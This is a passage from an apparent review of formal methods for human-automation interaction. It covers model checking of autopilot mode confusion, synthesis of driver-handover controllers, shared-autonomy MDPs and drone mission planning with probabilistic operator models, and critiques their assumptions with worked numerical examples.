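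The same method can test a repair. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the problem by hand, looking for mode changes that the pilot does not command. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby made this change in his description, Murφ found a new mismatch. If the pilot told the aircraft to hold its current altitude, the autopilot disarmed capture while the pilot still expected it to be armed.

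Rushby fixed this too, and the program found another problem. If the aircraft had begun levelling off and the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel, the aircraft levelled off anyway. He made the autopilot ignore the button during that phase, and the next search found no errors. This did not settle whether pilots would want a button that sometimes does nothing, and Rushby says the best solution was not obvious.

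He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief about capture at any moment. As expected, this produced many mismatches. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and assumed that the pilot looks at it before every action. With the light, no pilot action led to a surprise, even for the forgetful pilot. A designer can thus check whether a display gives enough information to a pilot who reads it.

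The search shows that a mismatch is possible, but not how often one will occur. If pilots change the climb setting during levelling off on one climb in 200, and half of them overlook the missing letters, the aircraft will overshoot once in 400 climbs. If they do so on one climb in 20,000, it will overshoot once in 40,000. The sequence of events in the table is the same in both cases, so a designer who has to meet a probability bound also needs data on how pilots behave.

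Rushby's method also leaves out fatigue and limited attention. He acknowledges that it cannot detect problems caused by excessive demands on attention or by difficulty in recalling the right mental model. The forgetful pilot can forget at any time, but is no more likely to do so after ten hours on duty than after one. The method also doesn't account for differences between pilots unless the analyst writes another mental model and repeats the search. Rushby considers one plausible model enough because he wants to find designs that are likely to cause errors, not to explain any particular person's thinking.

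Rushby tested the method on a problem that others had already found, and he says he does not know whether his description matches the real autopilot. The test shows that the method can recover a known surprise and expose flaws in a proposed repair. Finding an unknown surprise that pilots later confirmed in a real cockpit would be much stronger evidence.

### From mode logic to predicted performance

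Other researchers applied model checking more widely. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) reviews work on the usability of interfaces, on mode confusion and on whether a system remains safe when people carry out their tasks in the ways an analyst has described. It also points out that these methods handle large systems less well than simulation does, and suggests using them alongside other techniques. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two methods to study pilots and automation. A model checker can cover every sequence in a small model, while a simulation can follow fewer sequences in more detail, including their timing.

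Designers also want to know how well people will perform with a proposed system, particularly when its automation fails. More automation improves routine performance, but when the automation fails, the operator does worse than with less of it. Sebok and Wickens call this pattern the lumberjack analogy, because a taller tree falls harder. It is Bainbridge's argument in a form that researchers can test. In work published in 2017, Sebok and Wickens built it into three software tools, for an aircraft's flight management system, a remotely controlled robotic arm and a process control system.

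They checked each tool differently. They compared the flight management tool's ranking of three designs with the judgement of experts, and the robotic arm tool's predictions of complacency with how people actually performed. For process control, they compared predicted and measured times to find and repair faults under four levels of automation support. Agreement with experts is the weakest of these tests, because the experts and the tool may share mistaken assumptions. Comparisons with measured performance are more informative, but a rare failure is hard to reproduce in an experiment, since participants who have seen one failure will be watching for the next.

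A designer may need to look for problems before there is enough detail for either kind of model. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a method for this stage in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. "Left shifting" means moving an activity earlier in a project. The analyst diagrams what the person and the machine each do and marks every point where information passes between them. For each point, the analyst works through a list of general failures, such as output that is wrong, unstable or too hard to understand in the time available. The analyst then adapts these failures to the application and traces their causes and effects through the diagram.

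Larwood and colleagues use the example of hypothetical software that recommends a new landing order to an air traffic controller when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. A real incident in December 2023 inspired the example. A busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. In the example, the controller cannot understand a recommendation. The controller may then start to ignore the software, even when it is right, or accept its recommendations without understanding them. Larwood and colleagues also trace backwards to possible causes, such as software whose recommended order changes after tiny changes in its input.

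The two responses call for different remedies, and it is useful to discover this during design. But the method lists possible failures without their probabilities, and the length and quality of the list depend on the analysts. Larwood and colleagues report no trial in which their method found problems that other methods had missed.

### People who do what no model predicted

Many human-factors researchers object to relying on such predictions. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that serious accidents increasingly result from combinations of circumstances that nobody anticipated. They cite Boeing's figures for 75 fatal commercial jet accidents between 2003 and 2012, most of which involved no major component failure. In unanticipated situations, people often keep the system from failing.

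After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami cut all power to several units at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant, the prepared procedures no longer applied. Operators powered sensors with car batteries to find out what state the plant was in. An analyst who listed the operators' possible actions in advance would probably have left this one out.

A model built from known procedures can also classify good judgement as error. In 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in Germany after an automatic collision-avoidance system and a human air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions, and one crew followed the controller. Feary and Roth cite later research in which crews sometimes had good reasons to disregard the automatic system, so the accident does not show that crews should always obey it. A designer who treated every such departure as an error and made it impossible would also prevent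 crews from disregarding the system when they were right to do so.

On this view, a designer should focus less on predicting what people will do and more on letting them see what the machine is doing and correct it. Williams quotes the accident report on the solar-powered drone Helios, which broke up in turbulence in 2003. The report found that the pilot's control panel was not designed to let the pilot recognise an impending loss of control or stabilise the aircraft directly. A model of how pilots usually react would have done little to help a pilot who lacked the necessary controls.

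Modelers can accept much of this. Rushby presents model checking as an addition to experiments with people, and he uses it to look for faults without claiming to prove that none exist. He argues that a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than a partial search of the real system. Modelers can also test whether a machine is observable, as the capture light example shows. Feary and Roth themselves call for a systematic search for complicated scenarios, which a computer can help with.

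The 2009 crash of a Boeing 737 near Amsterdam shows both how formal analysis could predict an automation problem and how it could miss one. The crew knew that one of the aircraft's two radar altimeters had failed, but did not realise that it was also supplying the autothrottle, which reduced thrust too far and led to a stall. The display used the same indication for this behaviour as for the one the crew expected. If an analyst had modelled the altimeter fault and the display together, a model checker could have found the ambiguity. The airline and Boeing knew about the fault, and Boeing's written procedures recommended not using the associated autothrottle for an approach. But Boeing did not consider the fault a safety hazard, so an analyst might well have left it out. Designers' assumptions about how pilots would respond to a fault were later a central issue in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

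The more time operators have, the more a design can rely on them to improvise. Bainbridge observes that people can be impressive problem solvers, but are less effective under time pressure. The operators at Fukushima had time to look for batteries, but the captain in the simulator had only seconds before his aircraft passed 5,000 feet. For failures that unfold this quickly, the designer has to decide in advance what the machine will do and what it will leave to the person.

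## Synthesised controllers that pass control between machine and person, 2014

In 2014, two groups of researchers wrote software to design the handover between machine and person, whereas searches such as Rushby's find faults in existing designs. The software took a model of the task and some facts about the person, and produced a controller and rules for when the person should take charge. In both methods, either the machine or the person is in command at any moment. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016) later blended the two sets of commands into one in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*.

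### A task that automation cannot guarantee

Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, start from a specification that no fully automatic controller can meet in all circumstances. Their driving example uses a two-lane road divided into numbered squares. Car A drives itself and has to keep car B, just ahead, in sight without hitting anything. Car A can see two squares ahead if nothing blocks the view. Car C is in the other lane. In each time step, cars A and C can move up to two squares and car B up to one.

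Car C can spoil this task by cutting in between the other two. Car A then loses sight of car B and has no legal way around. Better software would not help, because car A cannot control car C.

Li and colleagues write such specifications in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, such as "every request is eventually followed by a reply". Each specification has the form "if the surroundings behave in these ways, the system will behave in those ways". Synthesis then becomes a game in which the surroundings make a move at each step and the controller responds. If the controller can always respond in a way that satisfies the specification, whatever moves the surroundings make, those responses define the controller to build. Otherwise, the surroundings have a winning strategy, called a counterstrategy.

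A synthesis program would normally report failure at this point. Li and colleagues instead use the counterstrategy as a list of moves to watch for. Other drivers are not usually trying to make the controller fail, so these moves may never occur. The automatic controller can operate until they do, and then the car asks the driver to take over.

### Conditions for a good handover

In 2013 the US road safety agency described a level of automation at which the car drives itself but may hand control back, with a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". From this description, Li and colleagues derive four criteria:

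- Monitoring: the decision to call the driver depends only on what has happened up to now, including the latest move of the other cars, and never on a prediction.
- Minimal intervention: the controller keeps a cost as low as possible. The cost combines the probability that a failure would really follow and the burden of having the person drive.
- Prescience: the call comes at least *T* steps before any unsafe state, where *T* is the driver's response time.
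- Conditional correctness: the automatic controller makes no error before the call, or in the *T* − 1 steps after it.

The driver can also take over at any time, for instance by pressing the brake, and the driver's commands then override the machine's. Li and colleagues reject letting the machine override the driver. They consider it unsafe because a complete model of the surroundings is hard to write.

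### Where to warn the driver

The algorithm represents the counterstrategy as a graph. Each node is a situation, and each arrow is a move by the surroundings together with a legal response by the controller. The controller can fail either at a dead end, where it has no legal response, or in a loop, where the surroundings can forever prevent it from achieving something it must achieve. The algorithm shrinks each loop to a single node, so that every path runs in one direction, from a starting situation towards a failure.

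Next, the algorithm deletes every node that is fewer than *T* moves from a failure, because a warning there would come too late. Each arrow has a weight, and the algorithm looks for the set of arrows with the lowest total weight that together block every path towards failure. If the surroundings never make the moves on those arrows, they cannot force a failure. Finding this set is the minimum cut problem, for which fast standard methods exist.

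The price of an arrow that does not lead straight into a failure is

price = penalty × distance / number of moves

where the distance is the smallest number of moves from the arrow's starting node to a failure, the number of moves counts what the surroundings can legally do at that node, and the designer sets the penalty. Distance raises the price because a driver who takes over early has to drive for longer. The division reflects an assumption that the surroundings choose among their legal moves at random, with equal probability. Li and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and say that other probabilities would work too.

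Suppose the penalty is 0.3 and the surroundings always have four legal moves. The starting situation is three moves from failure, and one of the four moves there is hostile. That move leads to a second situation, two moves from failure, where two of the four are hostile. Blocking the first hostile move adds 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.225 to the total penalty. Blocking the two later ones adds 0.3 × 2/4 = 0.15 each, or 0.30 together. The algorithm therefore blocks the early move, which gives the smaller total penalty, although each later move adds less on its own. If the second situation had only one hostile move, the algorithm would wait. With *T* = 2 it could not wait, because the later moves lead to situations only one move from failure.

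Each arrow in the cut becomes a rule such as "if the cars are in these positions now, the other cars will not be in those positions next". The algorithm adds these rules to the specification as assumptions and synthesises the automatic controller again, this time successfully. A separate monitor checks the rules while the car drives and alerts the driver as soon as one is broken.

In the driving example, *T* is 1. Car A starts on square 4, with car B directly ahead on 6 and car C behind in the other lane, on 1. The software calls the driver if the next positions are any of these:

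| Car B | Car C | Moves car C still needs to force a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | One |
| 6 | 3 | At least two |
| 6 | 5 | At least two |

Car A therefore hands over when car C first starts to catch up. In two of the three cases this is earlier than *T* requires, and if the driver of car C does not intend to cut in, the handover is unnecessary. Li and colleagues do not estimate how often that would happen, which would require data on how people drive.

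The paper proves that the algorithm always yields either a fully automatic controller or a combined one that meets all four criteria. The proof assumes that no failure is fewer than *T* steps from the start, and that the counterstrategy forces a failure as quickly as possible.

### What a single response time assumes

The method's model of the driver is a single number, *T*. Li and colleagues allow a different *T* for each driver and cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, depending on the driver and the task. They do not say how long a step lasts. If it lasted half a second, the example's *T* = 1 would be too short for everyone in that range, and the slowest drivers would need *T* = 5.

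According to *When Context Dominates* (2026), a driver retaking control has to regain awareness of the situation, interpret the request and get physically back to the controls. How long this should take may depend on the road as well as the driver. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), Gomaa, Engel and colleagues varied the time available in two user studies while participants typed text or searched for objects on a display. The researchers propose longer times for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings and shorter ones for hazards in simple surroundings.

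A designer could set *T* to the longest time any driver might need, but a larger *T* deletes more of the graph. The controller must then warn earlier, and the driver is likely to hear more calls that turn out to be unnecessary. If *T* exceeds the distance from the start to the nearest failure, the proof no longer applies.

The method assumes that the driver always responds within *T*, however large *T* is. Other researchers have treated the takeover as a matter of chance. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) predicted drivers' decisions better with a model in which the probability of taking over falls as trust in the car rises.

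The guarantee doesn't cover what happens once the driver has control. Li and colleagues let the driver respond to the road in any way, so the proof doesn't depend on driving skill. But it also gives no reason to expect the driver to succeed where the machine would have failed. Li and colleagues leave more detailed driver models to future work. One such model, in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), simulates a driver with delayed reactions and noisy perception in the moments after a takeover.

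In the model, the driver has the same information and the same possible moves as the automatic controller, and the counterstrategy defeats every way of choosing those moves. Even a perfect driver would therefore lose sight of car B if the other cars kept following the counterstrategy. The handover can still be useful in reality, because the other cars may stop short of cutting in and the driver can do things that the model leaves out. A person may, for instance, see further than the sensors or decide that following car B no longer matters.

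Li and colleagues also do not settle when the machine should take back control. They suggest that the software could keep monitoring after a takeover and tell the driver when the car reaches a situation the software can handle. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh's doctoral thesis (2017), presents the method almost unchanged and still lists this as future work.

### Attention as part of the model

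Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, treat the operator's readiness as something that changes by chance and that the machine can influence. They start with three MDPs:

- M_A describes the task when the machine is in control.
- M_H describes the same situations when the operator is in control, with the operator's own actions and probabilities.
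- M_C describes the operator's cognitive state, such as a level of attention. In place of actions it has events, for example a request to pay more attention. It specifies how likely each event is to change the operator's state, how much effort this costs and in which states the operator can take over.

The first example is a robot arm that has to put one small and one large object into a box. Working alone, the robot succeeds with probability 0.85 per attempt on the small object and 0.50 on the large one. When an operator steers the arm remotely, the probabilities for the same objects are 0.95 and 0.75. The operator is either fully attentive or not attentive at all, and can steer only when attentive. Each step takes 10 units of effort if it leaves the operator attentive and 5 if it does not.

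Fu and Topcu combine the three models into one MDP. A state of the combined model is a pair (*s*, *h*), where *s* is the state of the task and *h* the state of the operator. At each step, the strategy chooses a physical action *a*, to be carried out by either the machine or the operator, and a request *e* to the operator. The probability of reaching the new pair (*s′*, *h′*) is

T(s, a, s′) × T_C(h, e, h′)

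where T comes from M_A if the machine acts and from M_H if the operator acts. For example, suppose the operator responds to a request for attention with probability 0.75. If the robot reaches for the small object and asks for attention at the same time, the chance that both succeed is 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.6375. (Fu and Topcu multiply the same two numbers but print 0.7225, which is 0.85 squared.)

A strategy for the combined MDP specifies whether the machine or the operator is in control in every situation, and it can prepare for a handover by including a request for the operator's attention before it is needed.

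### Success against effort

The operator is better than the robot at both objects, so a designer who cared only about the task would involve the operator as much as possible. One who cared only about effort would never ask. Fu and Topcu look for strategies in between that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other strategy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. They computed both extremes and a compromise that gives the task a weight of 0.8 and effort a weight of 0.2:

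| Objects left | Operator attentive? | Task only | Effort only | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No | Robot takes small, asks for attention | Robot takes small | Robot takes small, asks for attention |
| Both | Yes | Operator takes large | Does not arise | Operator takes large |
| Large | No | Robot tries, asks for attention | Robot tries | Robot tries, asks for attention |
| Large | Yes | Operator takes it | Does not arise | Operator takes it |
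| Small | No | Robot tries, asks for attention | Robot tries | Robot tries |
| Small | Yes | Operator takes it, stays attentive | Does not arise | Operator takes it, may then relax |

The compromise differs from the task-only strategy only when the small object is the last one left, because an attentive operator saves fewer attempts on that object. Given their success rates, the robot needs two attempts on average for the large object and an attentive operator needs 1.33, a saving of 0.67. For the small object the averages are 1.18 and 1.05, a saving of 0.12, which is less than a fifth as much.

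If the robot kept trying, it would eventually finish the job without any help. The ordinary probability of success would then be 1 under all three strategies, so it would be no use for comparing them. Fu and Topcu therefore use a discounted probability, in which success counts for less the later it comes. With their discount factor of 0.98, finishing on the first step scores 1 and finishing on the tenth scores 0.98⁹, or about 0.83. They discount effort in the same way.

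Discounting suits a designer who wants the job done quickly, but the resulting score does not measure safety. A score of 0.83 could mean certain success after ten steps or an 83% chance of immediate success. To bound the probability of an accident, the designer has to calculate the finished strategy's undiscounted probabilities separately.

Fu and Topcu use Tchebycheff scalarisation to find compromises between the objectives. It first finds the best achievable value of each objective on its own, then picks the strategy whose largest weighted shortfall from these values is smallest. A small extra term breaks ties. This avoids a problem with the usual method, which maximises a weighted sum of the objectives. If the Pareto curve bends inwards somewhere, no choice of weights in that sum will find the strategies on that stretch.

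Their second example is a robot on a grid of 25 cells, which has either to visit two regions in order or to keep returning to a third, while avoiding obstacles. The probability of reaching the intended cell depends on the ground:

| Ground | Robot alone | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Grass | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Gravel | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Sand | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The operator's attention can be low, moderate or high, with a penalty of 1, 5 or 10, and the operator can steer only when it is high. Because one version of the task never ends, the algorithm works in two stages. It first finds the way to keep returning to the third region forever with the lowest penalty, and then the best compromise for getting to that point. The resulting strategies involve chance, so the robot may ask for attention on one visit to a cell and not on the next.

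### What each method needs to know about the person

Li and colleagues' method needs only the operator's response time, and it guarantees correct behaviour up to the handover. Fu and Topcu's method evaluates the whole mission, including the part the operator controls, but it requires the operator's success rate for every action in every situation and the probability that each request will change the operator's attention.

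The two descriptions can be connected, since choosing the response time *T* means deciding how often a late response is acceptable. The operator of the robot arm becomes attentive with probability 0.75 after each request, so the chance that this has happened within *k* steps is 1 − 0.25^k. A warning one step ahead would be early enough only 75% of the time. Two steps would raise the figure to 94%, and a designer who wanted 99.9% would need five.

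Fu and Topcu assume that all three models are given, and they suggest learning them from experiments. They also point out that a bored or tired operator may perform worse, whereas M_H uses the same success rates in every cognitive state that allows a takeover. They would replace M_H with a separate model for each of these states. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the task and the operator's attention do not affect each other within a step, but an operator who notices the robot drop something may well look up without being asked.

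The strategy's choice of action also depends on the operator's cognitive state, and Fu and Topcu do not say how a machine would measure it. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a way to measure it in a car. Eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch supply data to a neural network that predicts whether the driver would respond to a takeover request, how quickly and how well, with reported accuracies of 96%, 93% and 83%. The software then classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive.

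Their controller uses this classification to choose warnings and a speed. Two warnings and two speeds allow about 10¹⁴ possible controllers. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, searches for the best compromises between risk, annoyance to the driver and progress with the journey, while a probabilistic model checker calculates all three for each candidate. Calinescu and colleagues present this as work in progress and acknowledge that the hardest numbers to obtain are the rates at which drivers gain and lose attention under each combination of warnings and speed. They consider the network's errors tolerable because the car can stop safely by itself, so their safety argument does not depend on reading the driver correctly.

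Neither 2014 method was tested on people. Li and colleagues ran their algorithm on driving problems and called the results preliminary, and Fu and Topcu calculated their strategies from probabilities they had chosen themselves. The examples show that the algorithms work on small models, but provide no evidence that drivers would respond within *T* or that operators would become attentive as often as M_C predicts.

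Fu and Topcu's strategy also specifies what the operator should do after taking over. If both objects are on the table when the operator takes control of the arm, the strategy specifies picking up the large one, and the calculated values are correct only if the operator does so. The model accounts for an operator who is inattentive or clumsy, but not for one who follows a different plan.

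## Planning with a probabilistic model of the operator, 2015 to 2016

A drone operator may have good reasons to depart from a computed plan. Feng and colleagues left some decisions to the operator and gave each possible decision a probability, based on how that operator tends to choose. Their software then used these probabilities to compute the best plan for the drone.

### A surveillance flight with one operator

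The drone's mission is to capture images of targets along a road network. The map has six waypoints to observe, w1 to w6, and nine points on the roads between them, r1 to r9. It also marks danger zones, where flying is hazardous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

According to Feng and colleagues, such missions normally need at least two people, one to fly the drone and one to steer its camera and interpret the images. In their scenario, software does most of the flying, and a single operator handles the camera. If an image is poor, the operator has the drone circle the waypoint again to retake it. The operator also chooses which road the drone takes from three checkpoints, the waypoints w2, w5 and w6. The drone chooses its own route from the other waypoints.

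PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, a web page with the program code for the study, lists all the connections. These are the ones that matter most for the results:

| Connection | Points in between | Flight steps |
|---|---|---|
| w1 to w2 | r9 | 2 |
| w1 to w6 | r1, r2 | 3 |
| w2 to w6 | r7, r8 (danger zone) | 3 |
| w2 to w5 | r5, r4 | 3 |
| w5 to w6 | r3 | 2 |

Each flight step takes 60 units of time, and each extra circle takes 10. The drone can turn back at any point on a road.

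### The operator model

At each waypoint, the operator's workload is either low or high, with equal probability. In the study's main example, an attempt produces a good image with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload. If the image is poor, the drone circles and the operator tries again, with a newly drawn workload. If the image is good and the waypoint is a checkpoint, the operator picks one of the roads with fixed probabilities.

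The model represents fatigue by counting attempts. If *k* is the number of attempts so far and *p*(0) the accuracy of a rested operator, the accuracy is

p(k) = p(0) if k < T, and f · p(0) if k ≥ T

The threshold *T* sets how soon the operator tires, and the factor *f*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of accuracy that remains. With *T* = 10 and *f* = 0.7, the two accuracies fall to 0.63 and 0.56 after ten attempts and stay there for the rest of the mission.

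A few numbers therefore describe each operator. Proficient operators have higher accuracies, and operators who cope badly with a heavy workload have a larger gap between their two accuracies. *T* and *f* describe their stamina, and the road probabilities describe their habits.

Feng and colleagues had to assign probabilities to the roads because a strategy for an MDP settles every choice that the model leaves open. If the model had left the operator's road open, the software would have picked whichever road suited the drone and counted on the operator to agree. (A second version of the study treats the operator as an independent player whose choices have no known probabilities.)

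### Combining the two models

The drone model has 63 states: the six waypoints, eight angles of approach around each waypoint and the nine road points. Feng and colleagues combine it with the operator model by multiplying probabilities, as Fu and Topcu did, but only for actions that the two models share. One shared action is leaving a waypoint, which the drone does at a random angle. Any other action changes the state of only one model.

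The combined MDP has about 60,000 states, far more than the drone model, because each state also records the operator's condition and the progress of the mission. The 63 positions, 11 values of the attempt counter and 32 possible sets of waypoints visited since the start give 22,176 combinations, although the drone cannot reach all of them. Workload, image quality and the operator's latest road choice add more.

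To find the fastest plan, the software calculates the shortest expected time to the end of the mission from every state. "Expected" means the average over many missions. For a state *s*, this time is

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where *c* is the time that action *a* takes and P the probability that it leads to the next state *s′*. The best action in each state is the one that gives the minimum, and these actions together make up the strategy. Because the operator's habits are part of P, they affect the best action even in states where the drone alone decides.

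### Mission time against danger

In one mission, the drone starts at w1 and has to cover w1, w2 and w6. The fastest plan takes about 400 units on average, with 0.75 expected visits to a danger zone. Avoiding the zones altogether raises the average to at least 1,040 units.

The large difference comes from the checkpoint at w2. PRISM's code leaves the operator's road probabilities open, but the published figures follow closely if the operator picks r7 half the time and each of r5, r6 and r9 one time in six. Suppose the drone has flown to w2 first, which takes 120 units, and the operator has just obtained a good image. Let *D* be the expected time from there to w6. What happens next depends on the road:

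- r7 leads through the danger zone to w6 in 180 units.
- r9 leads back past w1 and on to w6 in 300 units.
- r5 and r6 lead away from w6. The drone's quickest option is to turn round, which takes 120 units, and let the operator choose again.

This gives

D = 1/2 · 180 + 1/6 · 300 + 2/6 · (120 + D)

so *D* is 270 and the mission takes 390 units. Each time the operator chooses, r7 is three times as likely as r9, and any other choice leads back to the same decision. The drone therefore crosses the danger zone in three missions out of four, which gives the 0.75 expected visits.

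A drone that has to avoid all danger zones must also turn back when the operator picks r7. Now only r9 leads to w6:

D = 1/6 · 300 + 5/6 · (120 + D)

*D* rises to 900 and the whole mission to 1,020 units. Repeated images add about 5 units to the fast plan and 14 to the safe one. Fatigue adds roughly 8 more to the safe plan, because the operator makes more attempts. The totals are 395 units for the fast plan and about 1,042 for the safe one, very close to the published figures.

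There are also plans in between. If the operator picks r5, for example, the drone can carry on to w5, where only one of the eight angles of departure lies in a danger zone. With an operator who is equally likely to pick any of the three ways out of w5, the three plans compare as follows, leaving out repeated images:

| If the operator picks r7 | If the operator picks r5 | Expected time | Expected zone visits |
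|---|---|---|---|
| Fly on | Turn back | 390 | 0.75 |
| Turn back | Carry on to w5 | 780 | 0.19 |
| Turn back | Turn back | 1,020 | 0 |

The middle plan is better than alternating between the other two. To average 0.19 visits by alternating, the drone would have to use the safe plan on three missions out of four, and the average mission would take about 860 time units.

Feng and colleagues plot the best achievable combinations of two objectives as a Pareto curve. Finding a plan for both objectives is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves efficiently. They suggest that the operator pick a point on the curve and that the software then compute the matching plan. They cite interviews in which drone experts said that operators need to understand the risks of a flight and the priorities of the mission.

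The curve assumes that the operator's habits stay the same, even though the operator is the person reading it. An operator who decides that the drone must avoid every danger zone could pick r9 at w2. The mission would then take 120 + 300 = 420 units, less than half the time of the computed safe plan. In this example, telling the operator which road to pick would help far more than improving the drone's strategy.

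The safe plan also relies on reversing the operator's choice. When the operator picks r7, the drone flies there, turns round, takes another image at w2 and waits for a new choice. The operator faces this decision six times per mission on average. The model assumes that the operator chooses with the same probabilities every time, even though the drone keeps coming back. A real person would probably become suspicious or annoyed, and might choose a different road or take manual control.

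An average also guarantees little about any single mission. Under the safe plan, the chance that the operator has still not picked r9 after ten choices is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, so roughly one mission in six takes at least 1,620 units. If the specification required completion within 1,500 units with probability 0.95, this plan would fail it, despite an average of about 1,040. The designer can use the same MDP to check such a bound, but has to specify it explicitly.

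### Plans for individual operators

For another version of this mission, Feng and colleagues minimised fuel use for two hypothetical operators, with each flight step using one unit of fuel. The first operator avoids danger and always picks r5 at w2 and r2 at w6. The second always picks r7 at w2 and r3 at w6, perhaps because they are poorly trained or too busy to notice the danger.

For the cautious operator, the best plan is to visit w6 first, return through w1 and finish at w2, which takes 8 units. The mission ends at w2, so the operator's habit of picking r5 there has no effect. For the second operator, the drone visits w2 first, and the operator then sends it straight through the danger zone to w6. This route takes 5 units.

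The difference matters because each plan works poorly with the other operator. Suppose again that both operators are equally likely to pick any of the three ways out of w5. If the drone starts towards w2 with the cautious operator, it eventually has to go through w5 and needs 11 units on average. If it starts towards w6 with the second operator, it needs 9.5 on average. The drone chooses its first road before the operator has made any choice, so it can only choose well if it already has a model of the operator's habits.

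The 5-unit plan uses less fuel because fuel was the only objective. Its lower fuel use does not mean that the method rewards recklessness or that the plan is safe for that operator. A designer who cared about danger zones would include them in the specification, as in the trade-off between time and danger.

Feng and colleagues propose building a library of operators' habits from training logs and from cognitive task analysis, which uses interviews and observation to find out how experts make decisions. An entry might record that, at three-way crossings with a bridge, an operator takes the bridge half the time. The software could then use it for a similar crossing on a new map.

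Such a library would need a lot of data. If *q* is the probability that the operator picks r7 at w2, and the other three roads share the rest equally, the safe plan's expected time without repeated images is

300 + 360/(1 − q)

Suppose a log contains 100 visits to such a checkpoint, and the operator picked the risky road on 50 of them. The 95% confidence interval for *q* runs from about 0.4 to 0.6, and the expected time ranges from 900 to 1,200 units. Few operators will have passed the same kind of checkpoint 100 times under similar conditions. Pooling records from many operators would narrow the intervals, but it would average out the individual differences that the library is meant to capture.

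### Why road choices matter more than fatigue

Feng and colleagues varied each of the operator's characteristics in turn. The expected time for a mission covering all six waypoints fell when the operator was more accurate, took longer to tire or was less affected by fatigue, and rose when the gap between the two accuracies was larger. These trends follow directly from the model's design, in which poorer images mean more circling, so they are a useful check on the code but not new evidence about people.

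In the three-waypoint mission, changing the road probabilities moved the Pareto curve most, followed by changing the accuracies and then the fatigue settings.

A rested operator, averaged over the two workloads, gets a good image with probability 0.85 and so needs about 1.2 attempts per image (1/0.85). A tired operator with *f* = 0.7 succeeds with probability 0.595 and needs about 1.7. The extra half attempt adds 5 units of time per image. An unhelpful road choice that makes the drone turn back adds 120 units, as much as fatigue adds over 24 images. The fast plan requires fewer than three images on average, so even an operator who was tired from the start would lengthen the mission by only about 14 units.

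The road probabilities have a much larger effect. The table shows the two extreme plans for three values of *q*, again without repeated images:

| Chance of picking r7 | Time if the drone flies on | Expected zone visits | Time if it always turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 480 | 0.50 | 780 |
| 50% | 390 | 0.75 | 1,020 |
| 75% | 336 | 0.90 | 1,740 |

An operator who often picks the risky road makes the fast plan faster and the safe plan much slower. This helps explain why Feng and colleagues describe the shift in their curves as irregular.

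The ranking depends on the chosen numbers. Accuracy appears to matter more than fatigue partly because Feng and colleagues tested very low accuracies. With accuracies of 0.2 under low workload and 0.1 under high workload, the operator needs 6.7 attempts per image. Fatigue starts only after ten attempts, when most fast missions are already over. If an extra circle took 100 units instead of 10, fatigue would add 50 units per image, which is too much to ignore.

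The model also lets fatigue and workload affect only the operator's work with the images, not the probabilities of choosing each road. Yet Feng and colleagues gave a heavy workload as one reason for the second operator's risky choices. They suggest linking road choices to workload and fatigue, which would make the plans differ more between operators. A tired operator might then set the mission back hundreds of units by choosing a poor road.

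### Fictional numbers and the data behind them

Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators and state that their experiments use "some fictional numbers". They chose values consistent with general trends in human-factors research, and their stated aim was to demonstrate the method. The study therefore shows that a computer can plan using a fairly detailed operator model, and how the plan changes with that model. It gives no estimate of how much time the method would save on a real mission or how much it would reduce the danger.

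The sources that Feng and colleagues cite support the direction of these trends but not their size. A 1988 compendium of engineering data reports that errors on many tasks increase with stress and decrease with proficiency. As evidence that operators differ, they cite a review of 53 studies that found introverts better than extraverts at visual detection. These findings justify making accuracy lower under high workload, but not choosing 0.9 and 0.8 over, say, 0.95 and 0.6.

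The fatigue factor has the most specific source, a 1990 US Navy report on vigilance. Makeig and Inlow (1993) describe experiments of this kind. Thirteen men, most of them Navy sonar students or instructors, sat with their eyes closed and pressed a button whenever they heard a burst of noise against a noisy background. About ten bursts came per minute, and each man completed two 28-minute sessions. On average, the men missed bursts more often after the first two or three minutes.

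Feng and colleagues cite the 1990 report for response rates that level off at 70–80% of their initial value. Makeig, Elliott and Postal, in *First Demonstration of an Alertness Monitoring/Management System*, cite the same report for a plateau at which people detect 70–80% of targets. The two readings agree if the listener detects nearly every target at first, as the sonar experiment intended. But for an operator who starts at 0.85, falling to 70–80% of targets means an *f* between 0.82 and 0.94. Under the second reading, the main example therefore exaggerates fatigue, since its *f* of 0.7 lowers accuracy to about 0.6. Even with this exaggeration, fatigue has far less effect than the choice of road.

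Applying the figures to drone operators also assumes that steering a camera with open eyes tires people in the same way as listening for noise with closed eyes, and that fatigue depends on the number of attempts. The sonar results, however, describe a decline over time. During a long flight between waypoints, a camera operator may recover, or may grow drowsy from having nothing to do.

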